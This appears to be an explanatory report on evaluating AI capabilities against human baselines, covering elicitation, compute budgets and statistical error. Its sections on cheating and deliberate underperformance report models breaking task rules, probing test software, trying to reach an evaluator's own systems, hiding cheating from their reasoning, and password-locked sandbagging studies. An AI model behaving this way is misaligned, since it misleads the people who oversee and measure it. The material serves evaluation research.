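A system that clearly beats the right group of people in a fair test has passed a human-level threshold on that test, and the evaluator doesn't need to find more skilled people to confirm it. But some thresholds depend on how far above people a system is, or how fast it is improving, and measuring those requires a scale that continues past the best human score.

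Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with human experts by how much computing time each needed to reach the same score. In TasteVal, the model proposes experiments, a separate AI agent carries them out, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it beat the experts by an uncertain margin.

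This measure also has a ceiling. Once a model passes the experts' final score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it got there, so later gains don't count. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with a strong earlier model and convert the result back to the original measure. For example, if the earlier model has a multiplier of 1.2 and a new one needs half as much computing, the new model gets 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Errors multiply too, so if both figures are 20% too high, the result is 44% too high.

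The choice of scale also affects how fast progress seems. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by computing time, but only every 14.6 months when measured by their final scores relative to the experts'. A company whose threshold is a doubled rate of progress would have to decide in advance which scale to use.

Evaluators can sometimes use records of past human work instead of collecting a new baseline. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR estimated the human effort behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours, or around $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. METR also learned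 from the interviews that contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which a list of winning entries would not have shown.

Evaluators can also use problems that nobody has solved, if someone can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A solution shows that the system has done something people had not yet managed. It is weaker evidence if few people had tried, because the problem may have been neglected rather than hard. A failure doesn't show that the system is below human level, since people failed too. Each problem can be used only once, because a published solution can end up in the next model's training data.

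## Getting the model's true best performance

A comparison with people can also underestimate the system, because a low score may reflect the test set-up instead of the system's ability. Suppose the employer's system completes only 40% of the 200 tasks. It may have reached its computing limit halfway through the longest ones, or the software around it may have failed to open large files. The employer would then be wrong to conclude that the system can't do the work.

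Evaluators reduce this error through better elicitation, which ranges from improving prompts to giving the model extra training. How much elicitation they need depends on the decision. The employer only needs to test the best set-up it would actually use, but a company that wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to match the best set-up a determined attacker could build.

### Prompts, tools and extra training

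Changing the prompt or the software takes little work and can change the result a lot, as it did for GPT-4.5 in the Turing test and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The developer's own software isn't always the best choice. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, and measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes using its own software. With Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the estimate was under an hour, though METR couldn't run it on exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working.

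Evaluators should tune the set-up on a development set that doesn't count towards the score, such as METR's practice tasks. Suppose the employer tries 20 prompts on the real 200 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 60%. If chance affects each prompt's score separately, the best one will score about 66%, above the pass mark of 63%. If the employer instead picks a prompt using 50 other tasks and runs it once on the 200, luck in choosing the prompt can't raise the final score.

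Evaluators can go further with task-specific training, which trains the model on examples of the kind of task in the test, again taken from outside the test set. If a few dozen examples produce a large jump, the model probably had the ability already and lacked only the right format or habit. With many thousands of examples, the training may have taught it something new. That difference matters for a claim about the model as it stands, but much less if anyone can download the model, because an attacker could do the same training.

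### Computing budget and repeated attempts

Evaluators usually measure an AI agent's budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on hacking tasks, the 80% time horizon of the strongest current models rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If a company set its threshold at an eight-hour working day, these models would be well below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

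A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Ten attempts with 5 million tokens each would use 50 million in total, but on this evidence all ten would probably fail.

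Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. AISI found that, among models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A company that relied on results from small token budgets would underestimate how fast scores were rising and set its early-warning mark too high.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind some of these results, describes simple ways to use a large budget. When the record of a run gets too long, the model replaces the earlier parts with a summary. The model can also submit up to 999 answers, although a second model ends the run if three or more in a row are essentially the same. Allowing this many answers is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attack has worked. It would be a poor way to test whether a model can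 do a junior engineer's job, because no maintainer would review that many versions of a bug fix.

A larger computing budget doesn't always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. When scores level off like this, a bigger budget probably wouldn't have changed the result, but if they are still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

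### Allowing for later improvement

A test result also becomes outdated as developers improve their models. No standard margin exists to account for these improvements, and Anthropic abandoned its fixed sixfold margin in effective compute. METR calculated a margin when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous over the next six months.

METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past few years. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, which gave later models a head start. It repeated the projection many times with resampled data and took the 97.5th percentile as a deliberately pessimistic figure. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the calculation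 would stay below 20 hours, about seven times the measured horizon, and that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would probably not be capable enough to pose the dangers it was considering.

This allowance is based mainly on the past trend. METR had been making such projections for only about eight months, and it warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could make them wrong. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on an enlarged set of tasks. That result doesn't refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models, but it suggests that a fivefold allowance was not excessive.

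### Scores inflated by cheating

Cheating causes the opposite error. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat on some of its hacking tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that weren't the target, and probed the test software for the answer. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible, the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

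AISI and METR both use AI monitors and human reviewers to find runs in which a model cheated. METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them. The monitor had previously caught 95% of known cheats by other models, but that doesn't show how well it would catch new kinds. Asking the model is less reliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they said the cheating was wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning.

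METR usually counts a confirmed cheat as a failure. This may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. The choice of how to count cheats greatly affected the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June.

| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 50% horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol, 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 2 h 45 min | 11.3 h (95% interval 5 to 40 h) |
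| Leave out | not reported | 71 h (13 to 11,400 h) |
| Count as successes | about 3 h 48 min | over 270 h |

The interval in the middle row is so wide because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

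If there is time, evaluators should close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. They should also prevent agents from seeing each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no earlier work to look at, 70% of agents that had seen this happen cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

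Some models cheat much more often than others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rates for the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 models below.

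| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

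Small differences in the table mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also don't carry over directly to capability tests. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, for example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

Runs need review even when cheating is rare. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated in only 14 runs, about 4% of the total, but counting those runs as successes would have made its time horizon nearly 40% longer.

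### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability through further training without the password. In their paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a few good examples were often enough to recover it. The method was less reliable without good examples, which people may be unable to write if the model's hidden ability exceeds their own.

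In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 exercise by AISI, training on one correct example restored full performance in models that researchers had trained to underperform. The same training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. In both studies, researchers had also created the sandbagging themselves, and a model that began sandbagging without being trained to might respond differently.

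METR looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found none. It concluded that significant sandbagging was unlikely, partly because the results were consistent with the trend and with other benchmarks. But it called its evidence weak and expected the model could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests.

A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill if the model can recognise the test, because it could then behave differently. In the earlier example, the chance that a system had a skill fell from 50% to 11% after one failure under good conditions, and to 1.5% after two. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a system with the skill would recognise the test and fail every task on purpose. The chance that it has the skill then falls only to 19% after one failure and about 15% after two, so a second test of the same kind adds little. A genuine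 success is still good evidence of the skill, since recognising a test doesn't give a model an ability it lacks.

### What a "cannot do it" finding must disclose

An outside evaluator can't discover everything that might make a low score misleading, so when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and its training. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. As Sato explained on the forum LessWrong, METR left the exact wording and some details out of the public report, but METR said this didn't affect its conclusions.

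In November METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table matches the main ones to the problems they address.

| Possible problem | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| The developer weakened the model for the test | It did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities |
| Training taught the model to hide its reasoning | It put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
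| The evaluator lacked the best methods | It had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The developer had seen stronger results | It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results |
| The model was unexpectedly strong | The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from its training compute |
| The model could tamper with the evidence | It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work |

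METR did not verify these statements, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with four companies in which METR got access to internal models with their raw reasoning, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact information about themselves, or withdraw without the public knowing. A credible report should state which assurances the evaluator checked and what control the developer had over publication.

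The evaluation report should also identify the exact version of the model and how long the evaluator had access to it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. Two days before sharing a preliminary report, METR learned that a bug might have affected the model it was testing. It collected most of its published results after that.

If the employer's system scores 40%, the report should describe the software, the prompts and any extra training, and show the success rate at several budgets up to the limit of $100 per task. It should give the score with cheats counted as successes and again with them counted as failures, the number of refusals, and any signs that the system recognised the test. It should also explain what caused the failures. METR found seven faulty or ambiguous tasks by reading GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failed runs, and removing them raised the model's measured time horizon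 from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. If the employer finds no such problems and the score has stopped rising with budget, the employer can reasonably conclude that this version can't do enough of its first-year engineers' logged tasks with these tools at $100 per task.

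## Statistical errors and how to avoid them

Even with good elicitation, chance affects a score, and careless analysis of an ordinary score can lead to a false conclusion. Most of these errors have simple remedies, but several work only if the evaluator chooses them before the test.

### Too few tasks

Suppose the employer cuts its test to 50 tasks to save money, and a system completes 42 of them, or 84%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's score and the score on the whole pool. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, it is

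√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.84 × 0.16/50) = 5.2 points

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 74% to 94%. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks. Miller recommends printing the standard error beside every score.

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated tests of systems with known success rates and found that, with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes. If the system had completed all 50 tasks, the standard error would be zero and the interval would include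 only 100%, which would wrongly rule out any chance of failure.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. It includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that true rate. For 42 out of 50 it runs from 71% to 92%, and for 50 out of 50 it runs from 93% to 100%. The choice of interval matters less on the employer's full test of 200 tasks, but using the Wilson interval still raises the number of successes needed to pass from 139 to 140.

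### Related tasks

Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose the employer draws 100 tasks from ten software projects, ten from each. A system that understands a project's code will probably do well on most of its tasks, so the tenth task from a project adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this with the within-group correlation *ρ*. It is 0 if tasks from the same project are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the system always passes or fails a project's tasks together. With *m* tasks per group, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor called the design effect:

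1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

Of the 3.7, 1 is the task's own variance and 2.7 comes from its covariance with the nine other tasks in its group. The 100 tasks therefore carry as much information as about 27 independent ones (100/3.7), and the interval should be √3.7 ≈ 1.9 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on maths problems made by varying the details in templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored the same model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten versions of each. The usual 95% intervals were about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

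The best remedy is to draw tasks from more sources. If that isn't possible, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are larger than ordinary ones when a system's scores on tasks in the same group tend to be above or below average together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

With few groups, though, the test itself contains too little information about how much groups differ. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the maths problems, these wider intervals contained the true score at least 93% of the time.

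A system that barely passes the employer's test would fail after this correction. Suppose the 200 tasks come from 20 projects, ten from each. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.037 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from 12 software projects. Even that low correlation would lower the bottom of the usual interval for 139 successes to 62%, just below the pass mark of 63%. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would run from 57% to 82%.

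### Repeated runs

A system's score can also vary between runs of the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The differences remained when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) suggests that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

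More runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. The employer cares about generalized accuracy because its engineers will face new tasks.

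A common mistake is to count every attempt as a separate task. Suppose a system scores 50% on 200 tasks, and its chance of success is spread evenly from 0% on the hardest task to 100% on the easiest. Miller's formulas then give the following intervals.

| Analysis | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One attempt per task | ±6.9 points |
| Five attempts per task, wrongly treated as 1,000 tasks | ±3.1 points |
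| Five attempts per task, averaged for each task first | ±4.7 points |
| Unlimited attempts per task | ±4.0 points |

### Treating "no significant difference" as equality

Suppose a system completes 40 out of 50 tasks (80%) and a group of engineers completes 44 out of another 50 (88%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from the system being 22 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the system is as good as the engineers, because the data are also consistent with it being 20 points worse. A smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so if a report treats the lack of one as proof of equality, a weaker system can pass more easily when the test is small.

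To show that two performances are about equal, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The evaluator can then use the 90% interval for the difference, which leaves a 5% chance of error on each side. A non-inferiority test checks that the system is not worse by more than the margin, and the system passes if the lower end of the interval is above minus the margin. An equivalence test checks that the system is neither worse nor better by more than the margin, and it passes if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the verdicts look like this.

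| 90% interval, system minus people | Excludes zero? | Shows non-inferiority? | Shows equivalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to +3 | no | yes | yes |
| −4 to −1 | yes | yes | yes |
| +2 to +9 | yes | yes | no |
| −12 to +4 | no | no | no |

The employer needs to show only non-inferiority, since it wouldn't object to a better engineer. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a case that requires equivalence. If researchers use a model instead of people to label data, and the labels should reflect how much people disagree, a model that is more consistent than people understates that disagreement.

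These tests need many tasks. Suppose the system and the engineers both have a true success rate of 80%, each side does *n* different tasks, and the margin is 5 points. The variance of the difference is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2/*n* = 0.32/*n*, so its standard error is √(0.32/*n*). To pass, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors above −5 points. The employer also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the two sides really are equal. In that case, the observed difference will be above −0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. The margin therefore has to cover both distances:

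(1.645 + 0.842) × √(0.32/*n*) = 0.05

*n* = 0.32 × (2.487/0.05)² ≈ 790

The employer needs about 790 tasks per side for a non-inferiority test. A two-sided equivalence test needs about 1,100 per side because chance can push the result over either limit, which raises the power term in the sample-size formula from 0.842 to 1.28. If the system is really 2 points worse than the engineers, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the non-inferiority test needs about 2,300 tasks per side.

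Giving both sides the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because hard tasks then lower both scores. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows that the number needed in a paired test depends on how often one side passes a task that the other fails. If this happens on 20% of tasks, 0.20 replaces 0.32 in the formula and the employer needs about 495 tasks. If it happens on 10%, the employer needs about 250. The paper uses the same formula for two-sided equivalence, but its published task counts are too low for that test because they give only about 60% power even if the two sides are equal.

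Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a version made cheaper to run, was as good as the original. None had a margin stated in advance. Models with equal scores can also behave differently. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

The margin should be based on the decision the test will inform. The employer might ask how many extra failures its team leads could handle. Another option, from *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), is to use a fraction of the normal variation between people, such as half. Choosing the smallest margin that the data satisfy doesn't test equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such margins only as limits on how large a difference could be, not as proof of equivalence.

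An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance can separate systems that look similar. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points on 635 paired items. GPT-5.3-chat with some added software was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. The best set-up of the older GPT-4.1 was not, and would have needed a margin of 12 points.

### Zero successes

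If a system fails 20 tasks out of 20, its true success rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *r*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A system that succeeds one time in seven would still fail 20 tries in a row about 5% of the time. After 20 failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is therefore about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick approximation to this limit, here 15%. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

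A clean record does little to distinguish between very low failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. If both rates seem equally likely at first, 520 prompts with no harmful output lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

Kaur recommends a better search for dangerous abilities rather than a bigger test. Suppose a skilled team would find a dangerous ability 90% of the time in a model that has it, and raise a false alarm 10% of the time in a model that doesn't. If the model was 50% likely to have the ability beforehand, one failed attempt by that team lowers the probability to 10%. This result holds only if the 90% figure is realistic, which depends on how well the team elicits the ability.

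### Running many tests

A company that runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.5% false-alarm rate, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 5%.

Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It uses p-values, which are the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The evaluator compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 5%/10, the next smallest with 5%/9, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used this correction to show that 12 models performed about equally well in both languages, within 10 points.

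Both corrections make real effects harder to detect, which is dangerous if missing a crossing is the worse error. A company could instead treat each alarm as provisional and repeat that test on new tasks. With ten tests, the chance that any of them gives a false alarm both times is about 2.5%. But if each test detects a real crossing 80% of the time, the test and its repeat will both detect it only 64% of the time, so the company should keep its precautions in place until the repeat is finished.

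If a claim requires a system to pass every test, no correction for multiple testing is needed. A system that falls short on any one ability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that ability by luck, however many other tests there are.

### Picking the best result

The highest score from many runs or prompts is partly luck, as with the employer's 20 equally good prompts. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that it affects whole leaderboards. Among equally good models, those near the top have mostly been lucky and those near the bottom unlucky.

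Companies can also benefit from luck by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, let a few companies do this. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's scale, roughly the lead a model needs to win 64% of votes against another model.

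Choosing between versions of a system by their test scores inflates the winner's score, and small test sets make this worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version whenever it scored higher. When each decision used 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on items the process had never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

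Separate practice tasks, which the employer already uses to choose its prompt, remove this bias but not random error. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused items gave an unbiased estimate of the improvement, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points.

### Changing the rules after seeing the results

If a system's true success rate is 60%, it has less than a 1% chance of passing the employer's 200-task test at the agreed mark of 63%. One of the three judges who set that mark had suggested 54%. If the employer sees a disappointing score and uses that judge's mark instead, the system's chance of passing rises to about 41%. Both marks are defensible, but choosing between them after seeing the score makes the result depend on what the employer hoped to find.

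Stopping a test as soon as the results look conclusive also makes errors more likely. If the employer checks the results after every 40 tasks and stops once the 95% interval excludes the pass mark, the chance of wrongly concluding that a system exactly at the mark is above or below it rises from 5% to about 14%.

A planned stopping rule can save money without this problem if it depends on how precise the estimate is instead of whether the system has succeeded. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes software that stops testing once an interval is narrow enough. In nine trials, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts while changing scores by less than a point on average. The software stops less readily when the success rate appears to be below 1%, because it might otherwise stop before a rare success.

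Scoring rules give evaluators even more freedom. When Singh changed only the program that extracts a model's final answer, the model's score on a maths test rose from 23% to 57%. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can also vary the model, prompt and sampling settings, deliberately or not, until they get the result they want.

Preregistration limits this freedom. The evaluator writes down the analysis plan before the test and publishes it or gives it to someone outside the team. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), people should agree on capability thresholds while designing a test, not debate them while running it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should also say which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance.

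A registered plan can still be ambiguous. In Singh's audit, a new reading of one sentence in the plan raised the number of claims with too little data from 1 to 5. Singh later decided that the new reading was wrong and returned to the original one. Readers can judge the change because Singh dated and published it.

### Treating the human score as exact

Suppose the employer replaces the judges' 63% with a measured human baseline. Sixteen first-year engineers each do many tasks and average 63%, and the system scores 70% on 200 tasks. If the employer treats 63% as exact, the system appears clearly better, with a lead of 7 points and an interval from about 1 to 13 points.

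But a different 16 engineers would have had a different average. If the engineers' individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of their average is 12/√16 = 3 points. The system's own standard error is 3.2 points, so the difference has a standard error of √(3² + 3.2²) = 4.4 points. The interval now runs from about 2 points worse to 16 points better, so the result is inconclusive.

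Giving the same 16 people more tasks would barely help, since the main uncertainty comes from which people took part. With 64 engineers, the standard error of their average would fall to 1.5 points. The employer should also report the spread of the engineers' scores. With a standard deviation of 12 points, a system that scores 63% matches the average engineer but is worse than about half of them.

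### Extrapolating beyond the hardest tasks

A confidence interval covers only tasks like those in the test. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 70% of four-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, and an employer wants to know about 32-hour projects. A straight line that falls 10 points with each doubling of task length predicts 40%, while an S-shaped curve predicts about 36%.

The agreement between the two curves is weak evidence of how the system would perform on 32-hour projects. If the system loses track of its work after a day, its true success rate on those projects could be zero without changing any result on tasks of up to eight hours. METR warns about time horizons above 16 hours because it also lacks long tasks.

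Human judgements of difficulty can be a poor guide to how hard a task will be for an AI system. NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A task that seems to an employer only slightly harder than the test may therefore be much harder for the system.

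The employer needs some tasks at the level it cares about, and even a few would help. If the system failed all ten of ten 32-hour projects, the upper limit on its success rate would be 26%, which is low enough to reject both curves. If the employer can't afford any such tasks, it should limit its claim to eight hours.

### A plan to fix before testing

The employer's plan could fit on one page:

1. The claim is that the system completes more than 63% of tasks like those in last year's log at the first attempt. It doesn't cover tasks longer than the longest in the test.
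2. The test has 200 tasks, with at most two from any one software project.
3. The team chooses the prompt and tools on separate practice tasks, then runs the system once on the real ones.
4. Refusals and confirmed cheats count as failures. Someone who hasn't seen the results removes any broken tasks.
5. The main result is a 95% Wilson interval, widened for related tasks using the correlation from an earlier system's results.
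6. Separate scores for bug fixes, new features and code reviews are secondary, and the team applies Holm's correction to them.
7. Nobody looks at the score until the system has finished all 200 tasks, and nobody adds tasks afterwards.
8. If the whole interval is above 63%, the company freezes hiring for six months. Otherwise it keeps hiring and tests again in three months with new tasks.
9. A colleague outside the team keeps a dated copy of the plan, and the final report lists every departure from it.

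The team should also check whether the test has enough tasks. Even if all 200 tasks are independent, a system with a true success rate of 70% would pass only about half the time. If that chance of passing is too low, the employer should add tasks now. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can run paired and clustered comparisons and correct for multiple tests.

### From a score to a decision

The cost rule for acting requires the probability that the system is above the pass mark. A confidence interval doesn't give this probability, but Bayesian statistics does, by combining the data with a starting belief called a prior.

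Return to the system that completed 42 out of 50 tasks, and suppose the pass mark is 80%. Bowyer and colleagues start by treating every true success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 42 successes and 8 failures, the relative probability of a true rate *θ* is proportional to

*θ*⁴² × (1 − *θ*)⁸

This curve is a Beta distribution. About 72% of the area under it lies above 80%, so the system is probably above that threshold, although the 95% interval was inconclusive.

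Two organisations can reasonably act differently on the same 72% probability. If an unnecessary hiring freeze would cost an employer four times as much as failing to freeze when it should, the employer should freeze hiring only above 4/(4 + 1) = 80%, so it keeps hiring. An AI company for which a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act above 10%, so it adds safeguards.

The same method shows whether more testing is worthwhile. If the system completed 42 of another 50 tasks, the probability would rise to about 82% and the employer would freeze hiring. The AI company would drop its safeguards only if the system completed 33 or fewer. That is unlikely, so the company has little reason to pay for the extra tests.

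The choice of prior matters when there are few data. Treating every success rate as equally likely implies a 20% chance that the system's true rate is above 80% before anyone tests it, which the evaluator may not believe. Suppose similar systems have scored around 70%, and the evaluator gives this the weight of 14 successes in 20 earlier tasks. If the system then succeeds on 42 of 50 tasks, the probability that its true rate is above 80% is about 52% with this prior, compared with 72% with the uniform one. With 168 successes in 200 tasks, which is also 84%, the probabilities are roughly 86% and 91%. An evaluator should therefore choose the prior before the test and report the result under at least one other.

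These probabilities also assume that the test is sound. Suppose there is a 15% chance that it isn't, for example because the system had seen the answers, and that the score would then carry no information. With the first prior, the probability that the system is above the mark becomes

0.85 × 72% + 0.15 × 20% ≈ 64%

Jackson and colleagues propose a larger version of this calculation, a Bayesian network, for deciding whether AI has crossed a cyber risk threshold. It links the probabilities of many factors, so an evaluator can combine test results with other evidence, such as reports of real attacks, and update the estimate as new evidence arrives.

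More tasks of the same kind can't remove the doubt about whether the test measures the right ability. Even if they raised the first probability to 100%, the total would be only 0.85 × 100% + 0.15 × 20% = 88%. To raise it further, the evaluator needs evidence that the test measures that ability.

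## Telling competence from imitation

A system might pass the employer's test because it has memorised the fixes, or because it uses a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers on this test but fails elsewhere. Better tests can detect both. Some philosophers also argue that a system could respond correctly to everything and still understand nothing. Whether any test can show understanding is an older and harder question.

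### Block's table and Shieber's reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that holds conversations by looking them up. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, such as the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

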